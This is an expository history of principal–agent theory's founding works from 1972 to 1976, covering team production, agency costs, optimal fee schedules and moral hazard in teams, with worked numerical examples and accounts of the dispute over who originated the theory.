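# The origins of principal–agent theory, 1972–1976

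## The agency problem and how it got its name

Principal–agent theory, or agency theory, is the part of economics and political science that studies what happens when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, whose interests or attitudes to risk differ from the agent's. Four works of the 1970s founded the theory. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz wrote on team production in 1972. In 1973 the economist Stephen Ross, in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, and Barry Mitnick, a doctoral student in political science, separately proposed a general theory of agency. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) described the costs that agency imposes on a company's owners and managers.

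### An owner and a manager

Suppose a woman owns a workshop and hires a manager to run it. She is the principal and he is the agent. The workshop earns $200,000 before his pay in a good year and $100,000 in a bad one. The chance of a good year is 80 per cent if he works hard and 40 per cent if he doesn't. Hard work brings in $40,000 more on average ($180,000 against $140,000), and he would want at least $10,000 in extra pay to make up for the effort. She pays him a flat salary of $60,000.

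The manager coasts, because the $10,000 of effort would fall entirely on him and the $40,000 would go entirely to the principal. She can't tell from the accounts what he did, since even a hard-working manager has a bad year one time in five. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, treats this uncertainty as essential to the problem, because if the agent's action fully determined the outcome, the principal could work out the action from the result. Moral hazard is the tendency to act differently when others bear part of the cost and cannot fully observe the act. The term comes from fire insurance, which makes policyholders less careful and, in the extreme case, gives them a motive for arson.

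Both would be better off if the owner could see how the manager worked, because she could then offer him $75,000 on condition that he worked hard. After allowing for his effort, he would have $65,000 instead of $60,000, and she would keep an average of $105,000 instead of $80,000. The flat salary is therefore not Pareto-efficient, meaning that a change could benefit one party without harming the other. Ross cautioned that this standard is a little naive here because it assumes everyone has perfect information, and the owner's problem is that she lacks it.

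She might instead tie his pay to the result by giving him a bonus only in good years. Hard work raises his chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, so any bonus above $25,000 would be worth the effort if he cared only about his average payoff. But most people also care about risk. A risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff, such as a certain $24,000 over a four-in-five chance of $30,000. To make him accept the gamble, she must pay him more on average, even though she may own other businesses and could have borne the risk more easily herself. Arrow finds the same conflict in sharecropping. A fixed rent would give the tenant farmer the strongest reason to work, but it would also leave a poor man with all the risks of weather and price, so landlord and tenant split the crop.

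### Two definitions

Ross defined the agency relationship broadly, as one that arises when one party acts "for, on behalf of, or as representative for" another in a particular domain of decisions. He thought examples were universal, and mentioned employer and employee, and the state and the governed. Jensen and Meckling defined it more narrowly, as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service on their behalf and give the agent some authority to decide.

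An elected representative fits Ross's definition almost word for word, since she acts for her constituents in the domain of legislation. She fits the narrower definition, which requires a contract, less easily. Voters do delegate authority to her, but nobody signs anything, and the people who voted for her opponent did not engage her at all. Jensen and Meckling would presumably have replied that a contract can be implicit. They count governmental authorities among the places where the agency problem arises, and they describe even cities and states as meeting points for contracts among individuals. But if a contract needs neither written terms nor the consent of everyone it binds, requiring one does not exclude much.

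Two co-authors are harder to classify as principal and agent. Jensen and Meckling used their own article as an example, writing that agency costs arise in any cooperative effort, even where there is no clear principal and agent. An author who spends an evening checking references gives up the whole evening but shares the credit. Ross's definition can cover the pair if the roles alternate, so that whoever drafts the proofs acts for the other in that domain and the other does the same elsewhere. The contract definition does not cover them, because neither author has engaged the other. Jensen and Meckling's claim therefore fits awkwardly with their own definition of agency costs, which refers to what a principal spends, what an agent spends and what the principal still loses. They noticed the similarity to Alchian and Demsetz's problem of team production, in which several people make something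 together and the output is not a sum of individual outputs.

Later usage was broader than either definition. By 1984 Arrow was treating a careless motorist as the agent and the person he injures as the principal, though he admitted that the language may seem odd. The motorist isn't acting on anyone else's behalf. His case resembles the workshop only in that one person's unobserved choice affects another's welfare.

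### What existed before 1972

Adam Smith described the agency problem in 1776, in a passage that Jensen and Meckling placed at the head of their article. He wrote that the directors of joint-stock companies manage other people's money, and that nobody should expect them to watch over it as partners watch over their own. He reasoned that negligence and extravagance must therefore always prevail, "more or less", in such companies. A theory would have had to explain how much negligence to expect and what might limit it, but Smith did not. He concluded that joint-stock companies had seldom held their own in foreign trade without a monopoly, which makes it hard to explain why investors later entrusted so much of the economy to them.

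Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means returned to the matter in 1932, in a book on the modern American corporation, which shareholders own but managers control. The law-review article *On the Origins* (2019) finds a gap in their analysis because they implicitly assumed that shareholders had at least as much information, knowledge and skill as the managers. If that were true, the workshop owner would know what her manager ought to be doing, and the most interesting part of her problem would disappear. This criticism calls for some caution, since Mizruchi (2004) argues that later theorists read Berle and Means selectively, and misleadingly, on the role of the board of directors.

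In 1937, Ronald Coase asked why firms exist. His answer, as Jensen and Meckling summarize it, was that using markets is costly, and that an activity moves inside a firm when direction by authority costs less. This explains which activities take place inside a firm, but not why an employee would do the work well once directed.

Arrow came closest in 1963, when he set out in *Uncertainty and Medical Care* to explain why the market for medical care looks so unlike other markets. He assumed that people are risk-averse, showed why they would want insurance, and then described moral hazard as a practical limit on it, since the cost of treatment depends not only on the illness but also on the patient's choice of doctor and willingness to use medical services. In his argument, the doctor is an agent of both the patient and the insurer. Patients know less than their doctors and must delegate much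 of their freedom of choice to them, which constrains the doctor "just as any agent would" be. Insurers rely on the same doctor to certify that treatment is necessary, although nobody controls the doctor.

Arrow treated risk sharing and moral hazard, the two halves of the later theory, separately. In an appendix he proved that when insurer and insured are both risk-averse, and there are no costs beyond covering the losses, an efficient policy compensates part but not all of each additional dollar of loss. The theorem concerns how two people should divide a risk that neither can influence. He also discussed moral hazard, where the insured person does influence the risk, but proved no theorem about it.

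Robert Wilson's theory of syndicates, published in 1968, extended the analysis of how to divide risk. As Pratt and Zeckhauser describe the problem, the members of a syndicate must agree on which monetary risk to take and how to divide the payoff. Ross took from Wilson the idea of a sharing rule that gives both parties the same attitude to risky payoffs. But the members of a syndicate decide together, so none of them is uncertain about what the others did. Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser addressed that uncertainty in their 1971 work on insurance, and Ross credits them with a detailed study of how hard it is to monitor another person's act.

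To build a general theory, someone had to treat the doctor, the director and the policyholder as cases of one problem and derive results about it. Anthony Downs had already referred to agents in his 1957 economic theory of democracy, and Hanna Pitkin had written of agents and principals in her 1967 book on political representation, but neither proposed a theory of agency.

### Two papers from one university

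Ross, then a young economist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave his paper at the economists' annual meeting in December 1972, and the *American Economic Review* printed it in its May 1973 proceedings issue. Most of its six pages are about how a principal should set an agent's pay. At the start, Ross remarks that much of the existing work on moral hazard had dealt with problems of agency without studying the agency relationship explicitly.

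Mitnick was also at Pennsylvania but came to the subject by a different route. In *Origin of the Theory of Agency* (2006), he traces his idea to a remark Alchian made in 1965 about company managers. Alchian's point was that owners do better to tolerate some misconduct by managers when detecting and stopping it would cost more than it saves. Mitnick realized that the same was true of agents of every kind, and he began writing in the autumn of 1972.

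Early in 1973 a professor, Stephen Elkin, asked Mitnick what his dissertation would be about. Elkin then sent him to Ross, whose recent conference paper had used the name "theory of agency". Mitnick answered that he had chosen the same name himself, because he had been studying the law of agency, which governs how one person acts for another, and because "agency" was the ordinary word. By his account, he did not see Ross's paper until it appeared in May. He then went to see Ross, perhaps in June, and they talked briefly about how an agent can pick what the principal wants without knowing the principal's preferences, which Ross called the "ice cream cone problem." Ross thought the problem essentially insoluble without more information about those preferences. Mitnick believed that social norms and institutions supply that information or make it unnecessary.

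Later that year, Mitnick presented his paper, which included a short summary and critique of Ross, to the American Political Science Association in New Orleans. His dissertation followed in 1974. In *Papers on the Theory of Agency*, Mitnick lists an article in the Winter 1975 issue of *Public Choice* as the first on the theory to appear in a regular issue of any academic journal, rather than in conference proceedings.

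Jensen and Meckling were working on their paper at the University of Rochester during the same months. *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition* (Gindis, 2020) dates their first draft to the middle of 1973. The paper grew out of an invitation to a conference in Interlaken, Switzerland, to give a deliberately controversial lecture along the lines of Milton Friedman's view that the business of business is to maximize profits. Jensen recalled that the more they looked, the less they could defend profit maximization as a description of what firms do, because firms consist of individuals with their own interests. They gave the paper at Interlaken in June 1974. The *Bell Journal of Economics* rejected it outright, and it appeared in the autumn of 1976 in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, which Jensen edited.

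### The dispute over credit

Writers often cite Jensen and Meckling for agency theory. Mitnick calls this a mistake when the citation is meant to identify the theory's origin. In his view, they originated a variant of an agency theory of the firm, while he and Ross originated the general theory. Mitnick clearly has a stake in the question, but the 1976 article supports his view that the general theory did not begin with Jensen and Meckling. They refer to a growing literature on agency relationships, cite Ross and Wilson as part of it, and say that they are taking up only a small part of a general problem. They claim that their approach is new because earlier writers had mostly asked how a principal should design the agent's contract, whereas they wanted to explain the contracts that owners and managers actually make.

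Mitnick's independence of Ross is harder to establish. Ross published first, the two men worked at the same university, and Mitnick had heard of Ross's paper before he presented his own. The evidence that Mitnick already had the idea and the name is mainly his own recollection, written more than thirty years later, though he names two members of his dissertation committee who knew the work. The best outside support is a 2005 review of agency theory by the sociologist Susan Shapiro. In a passage that Mitnick quotes, she wrote that a general theory emerged in political science at the same time as in economics, "apparently independently". That qualified wording seems about right. TheoryHub's *Agency Theory*, a reference entry hosted by Newcastle University, likewise describes the two contributions as largely independent. The University of Pittsburgh is less cautious, but it is Mitnick's employer,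 and it states the claim of independence without qualification.

Mitnick also objects to how Kathleen Eisenhardt treats him in *Agency Theory*, an influential 1989 review that brought the theory to management scholars. She lists him as someone who used agency theory in political science, and he thinks she should have listed him as an originator. Her list is a poor guide to who originated the theory, because it also gives Spence and Zeckhauser's 1971 paper as a use of agency theory in economics, two years before either Ross or Mitnick had written down a theory of that name.

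Jensen and Meckling's paper met other objections to its originality when they first presented it, at a Rochester workshop. Their colleague George Benston asked what was new, since accountants had been discussing agency relations for decades under the name of stewardship. Others, as Jensen remembered it, accused the pair of plagiarizing Alchian. The charge had some basis, because at a 1968 symposium that Jensen and Meckling both attended, Alchian had argued that economists should analyse the individuals within a firm and their conflicts of interest. He had also written of an "ownership–agency relation". Gindis accepts the resemblance but credits Jensen and Meckling with specifying agency costs and comparing ownership structures in detail.

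## Team production and the monitor who keeps the surplus

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), published four years after that symposium, Alchian and Harold Demsetz, his colleague at the University of California, Los Angeles, offered an explanation of why firms have owners. They began with people who work side by side and share the proceeds, with nobody in charge, rather than with an owner who cannot see how hard one manager works, as in the earlier workshop example. They asked why the group would want a boss.

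### Two men and a truck

A farmer who grows 10 per cent more wheat and sells it at the going price earns 10 per cent more, so the sale both measures and rewards his work. Alchian and Demsetz contrast him with two men who lift heavy cargo into a truck together. Nobody can tell from the total weight loaded in a day how much each man contributed.

Let X and Y be the amounts of work two people do, and Z their output. If Z = aX² + bY², where a and b are constants, the first person produces aX² and the second produces bY², whatever the other does. The cross-partial derivative, ∂²Z/∂X∂Y, measures how much one person's extra work changes the productivity of the other's. It is zero in this case, but not in team production. For example, if Z = XY, with X = 3 and Y = 4, the pair produce 12, but they would produce nothing if either stopped working. Each can therefore claim to have produced all 12, and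 the total gives no basis for dividing it between them.

The argument depends on individual contributions being costly to measure, and a non-zero cross-partial is only one reason why they might be. If two men throw separate boxes into one truck, their output is separable, but nobody could work out either man's share from the day's total.

### Why slacking pays

Suppose a day's slacking costs the team $100 and is worth $30 to the slacker. If he bore the full cost, he would work. In a team of two with equal shares, he loses $50 by slacking, so he still works. In a team of five, he loses only $20 and comes out $10 ahead, so he shirks, meaning he works less than he would if he bore the full cost. If all five do the same, each loses $100 and gains $30, so each would prefer a team in which nobody, including himself, shirked.

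The members could watch one another. Alchian and Demsetz mention clues to shirking, such as how quickly a man moves to the next piece, how many cigarette breaks he takes and whether the load tilts towards his side. If watching cost nothing, nobody would shirk. But suppose an hour of watching costs $30, and the first hour saves the team $100, the second $50 and the third $20. The team should pay for two hours and put up with the slacking that a third would catch. In general, a team should pay for more detection until the marginal gain equals the marginal cost. For this reason, universities tolerate professors' private use of office telephones and postage, and pay them lower salaries because of it. Alchian had reasoned the same way about managers in the 1965 remark that Mitnick started from.

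Competition for places on the team would not solve the problem. An outsider could offer to replace a shirker for a smaller share, but he would have to know where the shirking was, and if he could find out easily, the existing members probably could too. He would also have no better reason to work once he joined. If he won his place by accepting 15 per cent instead of a fifth, he would bear only $15 of the $100 his slacking cost.

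### Who will monitor the monitor?

The team can appoint someone to specialize in monitoring. Alchian and Demsetz use "monitoring" to include assigning tasks and setting rewards as well as watching. Their monitor is more like a football coach, who chooses the tactics, than a captain, who observes and reports.

The monitor can shirk as well. Suppose a day of careful monitoring takes effort he would pay $30 to avoid, and prevents $100 of losses. On a fixed wage he bears none of the loss from slacking, and with a one-fifth share he bears $20, so he slacks in both cases. Alchian and Demsetz's solution is to make him the residual claimant, the party who keeps what is left after paying everyone else the agreed amounts. He then bears the whole $100 and does the work. The team needs no second monitor to watch him, because he alone bears the losses from his slacking.

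That holds only if he can pay the agreed amounts in a bad year. Alchian and Demsetz therefore expect owners to commit machines, buildings and other resaleable property to the firm. A residual claimant also gains by short-changing his employees. Pensions and accident insurance are harder to check than wages, and Alchian and Demsetz see trade unions partly as specialists whom employees hire to monitor the employer.

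In their definition, the owner of the "classical" firm holds five rights:

1. to be the residual claimant;
2. to observe how the team's members work;
3. to be the central party common to all their contracts;
4. to change the membership of the team;
5. to sell these rights.

The third and fourth rights let the owner replace one person without renegotiating with everyone else. The right to sell lets him collect the value of future improvements now, because a buyer will pay more for a better-run team.

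Risk has almost no part in this account. Frank Knight, an earlier theorist of the firm, had linked ownership with bearing risk, but Alchian and Demsetz conjecture that the distribution of risk does not explain why the classical firm exists. They concede only that risk aversion helps explain why one person doesn't own all of a team's resources. This is a large simplification, because a residual claimant bears the losses from a recession as well as those from his own idleness, so a cautious person might refuse the position.

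### The employer and the grocer

Alchian and Demsetz reject Coase's view that the firm differs from the market in its use of authority. They call the employer's special authority a delusion. An employer can fire or sue an employee, just as a customer can stop buying from a grocer or sue him for faulty goods. They argue that telling an employee to type one letter rather than file another is like telling the grocer to sell you tuna rather than bread. The grocer's clerk differs from the grocer's customer only because the clerk belongs to a team whose members all have contracts with one central party.

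Alchian and Demsetz are right that an employer's relationship with a clerk and a customer's with a grocer both rest on consent, and that either side can usually end them. But a grocer who loses one customer still has his shop, while a clerk who loses his job may lose his whole income. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* offers a way to explain the difference. It treats a firm as a collection of assets whose owner holds the residual control rights, meaning the right to decide how the assets are used wherever contracts leave the matter open. On that view, the employer's threat is stronger because he can shut the clerk out of the shop, whereas the customer cannot shut out the grocer.

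### Lawyers, non-profits and Yugoslav firms

Alchian and Demsetz used the theory to predict which workers would share profits. A foreman can direct dock workers in detail without loading the truck himself, but a manager can't tell what a lawyer is thinking by watching her. To direct her closely, he would have to prepare much of the case himself. Lawyers should therefore tend to form profit-sharing partnerships and monitor one another. These partnerships should be small, because each partner bears less of the loss from his own shirking as the number of partners grows. They should also be more common among relatives and old acquaintances, who know one another's working habits.

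Alchian and Demsetz expect more shirking in non-profits, because nobody can buy a controlling stake in one, improve its management and sell at a gain. They suggest that non-profits suit activities in which people want more shirking.

Yugoslavia was a harder test, because employees there shared the residual even in large industrial firms. Alchian and Demsetz expected most of these firms to turn to fixed wages if political constraints weakened. Until then, a manager who kept only part of the surplus would have more reason to shirk, so the firms should have developed some other check on him. Alchian and Demsetz identified this check as the workers' committees, which could recommend ending a manager's contract. But they already knew about the committees, so they were fitting their explanation to a known fact. They also assumed that when everyone shares the profit, the monitor's extra shirking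 reduces output by more than the members' extra effort raises it. Their evidence is that Western firms could adopt profit sharing and mostly do not, but other obstacles might explain that.

The theory fits the large corporation least well. Thousands of shareholders share the residual claim, so each bears little of the loss from not paying attention. Alchian and Demsetz reply that dissatisfied shareholders can sell, and that someone who buys up enough shares or votes can replace the managers. In a footnote, however, they suggest that shareholders may simply be the more optimistic investors, and that their residual claim does not generally make them better monitors. If so, shareholders in the largest firms keep the surplus without doing the monitoring.

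### The wheat farmer and the nexus of contracts

Alchian and Demsetz themselves raise the best counterexample to their claim that firms require team production. Suppose a farmer's wheat is easy to weigh, but its quality depends on how he grew it and is hard to check. The buyer might take over the farm to control his methods, creating a firm to deal with a measurement problem without any team. Alchian and Demsetz answer that the buyer could send an inspector instead, as people building a house hire an architect to supervise the contractor. Yet they admit that firms might form without team production, and call their claim a "readily revisable conjecture". This weakens that claim but not the rest of the argument, since a residual claimant has the same reason to check wheat as to watch dock workers.

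Jensen and Meckling pressed this objection in 1976. They sympathized with the emphasis on monitoring but called the emphasis on joint production "too narrow and therefore misleading", because firms face the same problems with suppliers, customers and creditors. They defined a private corporation as a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or connecting point, for contracts among individuals, and that has divisible residual claims on its assets and cash flows. Holders can generally sell these claims without the other parties' permission. Jensen and Meckling concluded that it makes little sense to distinguish what is inside a firm from what is outside it. For instance, a customer who returns a faulty product relies on a contract that continued after the sale.

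Jensen and Meckling's wider definition covers the wheat farmer easily, but it doesn't explain, as Alchian and Demsetz did, why the clerk is part of the grocer's firm and the customer isn't. It treats both as parties to contracts. Hart's view restores a boundary, since when one firm buys another, the buyer's owner gains control of the other firm's assets. Jensen and Meckling wrote that their definition had little substantive content, and that its value lay in the questions it raised about why particular contracts arise.

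Gindis finds that economists cited the definition but made little use of it, partly because most of them wanted to explain where firms begin and end. He connects its origin with the American debate over corporate responsibility, in which the campaigner Ralph Nader wanted the federal government to charter the largest corporations and require them to meet certain standards in return. If a corporation is only a meeting point for contracts, it cannot bear the cost of meeting such standards, which must fall on individuals, including shareholders. During the 1980s, lawyers trained in economics built a theory of corporate law on this idea, arguing that the law's purpose was to help private parties reduce the costs of agency and contracting.

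### The boat pullers' overseer

As an illustration, the economist Steven Cheung wrote in 1983 that in China before the communist regime, large groups of workers who towed boats from the shore agreed to hire a monitor to whip them. *Incentives matter* (2008), a blog post that quotes the passage, asks whether anyone knows if the story is true, so it is safer to treat it as a parable.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Alchian and Demsetz (1972), Dallas Cowboys Edition* points out that, as the story shows, workers may just as easily hire a boss as be hired by one. Cheung argued instead that even if every puller were perfectly honest, measuring each man's effort would cost too much, and the pullers would struggle to agree on another measure, so they would need someone to arbitrate. The story supports the demand for a monitor better than it supports Alchian and Demsetz's way of motivating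 him, since nothing in it suggests that the overseer kept the surplus. Perhaps a hired overseer was enough because the pullers could more easily notice when he stopped using the whip than when one of them slacked.

### Holmström and the balanced budget

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström 1982) gave a different reason why the residual claimant matters. Holmström proved that if partners can observe only their total output, no rule for dividing exactly that output among themselves (a balanced budget) will lead all of them to choose efficient effort.

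Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the reasoning. Let x be the team's output, aᵢ the effort of partner i, vᵢ(aᵢ) what that effort costs her, and sᵢ(x) her share. Effort is efficient when the last bit of it adds as much to output as it costs:

∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

But a partner looks at her own pay, and works until

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ)

Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, so that each partner receives all of any extra dollar. Two partners would then together have to receive two dollars for every extra dollar they produced. This short proof covers only smooth sharing rules, but Border also proves the result for rules with sudden jumps. Since nobody knows who slacked, everyone's pay must fall enough to deter each of them, and the cuts add up to more than the missing output.

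In the team of five, each member must lose at least $30 when output falls by $100. Their losses would have to total at least $150, but the team has only $100 to lose. Two members need to lose only $60 between them, so equal shares worked for the pair. Under the theorem, no way of sharing the output works even for two partners, because they can reduce their effort slightly. Near the efficient level, a small reduction saves a partner about as much as it costs the team, so the two partners would have to lose about $2 between them for each dollar of lost output.

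The remedy is to let money leave the team. Suppose five workers produce $1,000 when all work efficiently, at a cost in effort of $150 each. An outsider promises each worker $180 if output reaches $1,000 and nothing if it falls short. As long as the others work, a slacker gives up $180 to save at most $150, so nobody slacks, and the outsider keeps $100 without watching anyone. The workers could hardly enforce this penalty on themselves, because if they made only $900, they would all rather divide it than throw it away. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* concludes that monitoring was not the important part of Alchian and Demsetz's argument, since shareholders who don't monitor can still be useful as residual claimants. Holmström can therefore account for the passive shareholders who troubled Alchian and Demsetz in their footnote.

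His scheme also has weaknesses. VoxEU notes that the harsh penalty will not work if bad luck can also push output below the target. In 1984, Eswaran and Kotwal raised the problem that the outsider may also misbehave, which 鵜野 (2024) reviews in *階層組織の失敗*. In the example, the outsider keeps $100 if the team succeeds but $900 if it falls just short, so he would gain by secretly paying one worker $200 to slack.

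Other economists found teams that can work efficiently without an outsider. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that risk-averse members can sometimes reach efficient effort under a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when output is low. The budget can still balance if the member who is spared receives what the others lose. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, considers teams with several measures of output and gives the condition for combining efficiency with a balanced budget as Σa(i)/(n − 1) < m, where n is the number of members, a(i) the number of separate choices member i makes, and m the number of dimensions of output. Three people who each choose one level of effort fail this test if they can measure only the weight loaded, because 3/2 is more than 1. They generally pass if they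 can also measure breakages, because 3/2 is less than 2.

### A vote on the boss

Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach (2011), in *Monitoring in Teams*, tested in a laboratory whether teams would choose a specialist monitor. The details that follow come from the paper's 2008 draft. The main experiment had 180 students at the University of Erfurt, in groups of five team members and one observer. In each round a member received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a team project, which tripled them. When the group divided the proceeds equally, each token returned only 0.6 to its contributor, so a selfish member would keep all 10, although everyone would have 30 if all contributed fully.

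Monitoring tied the project's proceeds to individual contributions. Under one system, each member could buy one unit of monitoring for one token. Half the proceeds depended on contributions once members had bought two units in some groups or four in others, and a contributed token then returned 1.8 to its owner. With five units, all the proceeds depended on contributions, and the return was 3. Under the other system, the observer could buy the monitoring and take 25 per cent of the proceeds. The groups played five rounds without monitoring and five under each system, then voted three times on which system to use for the next five rounds.

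When monitoring cost members and observers the same, the members chose to monitor themselves in 71 of 72 votes. Their monitoring made contributing worthwhile 93 per cent of the time. Many bought monitoring even when the group did not need their unit, perhaps because one token was a small price for avoiding failure. When Grosse and colleagues then tripled the cost for members only, the observer won 11 of 18 votes. Even so, groups that kept monitoring themselves earned more than those that hired the observer.

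In a last version, with eight groups, Grosse and colleagues changed the payoffs so that a selfish member would never pay for monitoring. One group chose the observer in the first vote, four in the second and five in the third, as the members' own monitoring declined. This result is close to what Alchian and Demsetz described, but Grosse and colleagues had difficulty creating the right conditions, and small changes to the numbers removed important features of the problem. The observer also took a fixed share of the proceeds, whereas Alchian and Demsetz's monitor keeps everything above the agreed payments and so has a stronger reason to be careful.

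Studies of real firms raise a similar doubt. According to the draft, most evidence on worker-owned and profit-sharing firms suggests that these firms get more effort than average with fewer supervisors. Grosse and colleagues conclude that something other than free riding on monitoring may explain why workers seldom hold the residual claim. They mention other possible explanations, including workers' lack of capital and aversion to risk.

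## Designing the agent's pay and tolerating imperfect agents

Alchian and Demsetz left risk almost entirely out of their theory. In the model Ross published a few months later, differing attitudes to risk are the only source of conflict between principal and agent.

Ross's agent might be a manager who invests a client's money. He chooses an act, a (say, which shares to buy), before he knows the state of the world, θ (say, whether a recession is coming). The act and the state together determine the payoff, w(a, θ). The fee schedule, f, sets the agent's pay for each possible payoff, and the principal keeps the rest, w − f. Utility functions, G for the agent and U for the principal, measure how much each values a sum of money.

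Under a given schedule, the agent picks the act that maximizes his expected utility, E[G(f)], where E is the average over all possible states. The principal works out which act he would pick under each schedule and chooses the schedule that maximizes her own expected utility, E[U(w − f)]. She must also give him an expected utility of at least k, or he will work for someone else.

If the principal could tie the fee directly to the act, she could easily solve her problem by paying $1,000 for buying the shares she wanted and nothing for buying any others. Ross therefore lets the act affect the fee only through the payoff. He also assumes that both parties hold the same beliefs about how likely each state is. He acknowledges that this is a large omission, since people often hire an agent because he knows more than they do.

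Marvin Berhold had already used the terms "agent's problem" and "principal's problem" in 1971, in a model where the principal sets a fixed reward and a share of the profit. Mitnick classes Berhold's paper as a study of incentives rather than agency because nothing in the model represents one person acting for another. The distinction is slight, since Ross's agent also does little more than respond to a fee.

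### Sharing a gamble

Ross first considers how the two would divide the payoff if they cooperated. An efficient fee schedule maximizes E[U(w − f) + λG(f)], where λ is the weight on the agent's interests. They can do this separately for each payoff, which gives

U′(w − f) = λG′(f)

Here U′ and G′ are the extra utility each person gets from one more dollar. If the left side were larger, moving a dollar from the agent to the principal would increase the weighted total.

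Ross's principle of similarity concerns whether the two want the same act. It requires a fee schedule for which

U(w − f) = αG(f) + β

where α and β are constants and α is positive. The principal's utility is then the agent's utility on a different scale, much as Fahrenheit is Celsius on a different scale. Both rank every gamble in the same order, so the agent chooses what the principal would have chosen.

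Suppose the principal and the agent both have logarithmic utility and λ = 1/4. The efficiency condition becomes 1/(w − f) = 1/(4f), so f = w/5. The principal's utility, ln(4w/5), equals the agent's utility, ln(w/5), plus the constant ln 4, so the schedule satisfies both conditions.

Suppose this pair faces a choice between a sure payoff of $100 and an even chance of $50 or $180. The gamble pays $115 on average, but the agent's share would be $10 or $36, which he values about as much as a sure $19. He prefers the sure payoff, which gives him $20. The principal values her share of the gamble, $40 or $144, at about $76, so she also prefers the sure payoff, which gives her $80.

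### Conflict without laziness

Now suppose the fee is still one-fifth of the payoff, but the principal is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about the average, and the agent's utility is √f. The agent can choose a sure payoff of $100 or a gamble with equal chances of $240 and nothing. The principal's share averages $96 from the gamble and $80 from the sure payoff, so she prefers the gamble. The agent's average utility is √48/2, or about 3.5, from the gamble and √20, or about 4.5, from the sure payoff. He will choose the sure $100, although both options take the same amount of work.

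A flat fee would solve this conflict. A risk-neutral principal loses nothing by bearing all the risk, so she can pay the agent a flat $20 and ask for the gamble. The agent has no reason to refuse, and she keeps $100 on average. The workshop owner's flat salary failed because her manager disliked hard work, whereas Ross's agent cares which act he takes only because it affects his fee.

Flat pay works less well when the principal is also risk-averse, because she then wants the agent to carry part of the risk. But a schedule that divides each payoff efficiently can still leave them disagreeing about which risks to take. Suppose her utility is logarithmic, his is √f, and λ = 1. The efficient schedule gives him $1 out of a payoff of $3, $9 out of $15 and $36 out of $48. He prefers an even chance of $3 or $48 to a sure $15, because his average utility is (1 + 6)/2 = 3.5 instead of 3. She prefers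 the sure $15, which leaves her $6, because an even chance of $2 or $12 is worth only about $4.90 to her.

### When motivation and efficiency agree

Ross asked which pairs of people would never face this conflict, whatever the payoffs. The answer depends on risk tolerance, which is −U′/U″ for the principal and −G′/G″ for the agent. Both must be linear in the sum of money, with the same slope:

−U′/U″ = cw + d and −G′/G″ = cw + e

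where c, d and e are constants. Logarithmic utility has a slope of 1 and square-root utility a slope of 2. Two people with logarithmic utility therefore pass the test, as do two with square-root utility, but a mixed pair fails. For pairs that pass, the efficient fee is linear, meaning a fixed share of the payoff plus or minus a fixed sum. Ross showed that any two of the properties of efficiency, similarity and linearity imply the third.

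He then turned the question round and asked which payoff structures would avoid the conflict for every pair of people. When the principal has to motivate the agent, her best fee schedule satisfies

U′(w − f)/G′(f) = λ − ψ · d/dθ(w_a/w_θ)

In this equation, w_a and w_θ are the effects on the payoff of small changes in the act and the state, and ψ reflects how far the need to motivate the agent constrains her. Efficient sharing requires the ratio on the left to be the same in every state. It is the same if ψ is zero, or if the term after ψ depends only on the act. One way to make ψ zero is for a single act to pay at least as much as any other in every state, because everyone then chooses it. The term after ψ depends only on the act when

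w = H[θB(a) − C(a)]

where H, B and C can be any functions.

This class of payoffs includes problems in which the agent has to guess the state. For example, a shop's buyer might have to order stock before knowing demand, and the shop earns more the closer the order is to demand. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, an order of 50 is best for both the shop and any buyer whose pay rises with the shop's earnings, however cautious they are.

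Ross called this class of payoffs important and likely to arise in practice, but he also said that the principal's best pay schedule is generally not efficient. His optimism also depends on the agent not minding work. A buyer who dislikes research might order 50 units without checking last year's sales, which might justify ordering 80.

### An agent who dislikes work

Later models added this cost. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, distinguished their agent from Ross's on this point, since theirs would prefer to work less and their principal cares only about her share of the payoff. Shavell (1979), in *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship*, likewise required an efficient fee both to allocate risk and to give the agent a reason to act well.

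The two jobs conflict only if the agent is risk-averse. Harris and Raviv proved that if the agent is risk-neutral, he can pay the principal a fixed sum and keep the rest, and she gains nothing from monitoring him. In the workshop, the owner could charge the manager $105,000 a year. If he worked hard, he would keep $95,000 in a good year and lose $5,000 in a bad one. He would average $75,000, or $65,000 after subtracting the cost of his effort. If he coasted, he would get only $35,000. Both would be as well off as if she could watch him work, provided he was indifferent to risk and could cover the loss in a bad year.

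Even imperfect monitoring can help when the agent is risk-averse. The best contract Harris and Raviv derived pays the agent according to an agreed schedule if the monitor finds his work acceptable, and a lower fixed amount if not. Dismissal is one form of the lower payment, and they offer this as the reason such contracts are so common.

### Mirrlees's objection

Ross found the agent's choice using a first-order condition, which holds where a small change in the act makes no difference to the agent's expected utility. In a paper that circulated from 1975 but appeared in a journal only in 1999, the British economist James Mirrlees objected that this condition can also hold at acts the agent would never choose.

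Suppose an agent chooses how much to invest. Under a certain fee schedule, his expected utility peaks at 6 when he invests $2 million, falls to 3 at $5 million and rises to a lower peak of 5 at $8 million. The first-order condition holds at all three amounts, so a principal who relied on it might design the schedule expecting him to invest $8 million, when he would actually invest $2 million. Even under the principal's best schedule, the agent may be indifferent between two acts that are far apart, so that a slight change in the fee would make him switch. This limits which schedules she can choose, but the first-order condition doesn't capture that limit because it depends only on how the agent's utility changes near each act.

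The objection doesn't affect Ross's principle of similarity, because two people who rank all gambles alike have the same best act however many peaks their expected utility has. His formula for payoff structures is more vulnerable, because he derived it from the first-order condition.

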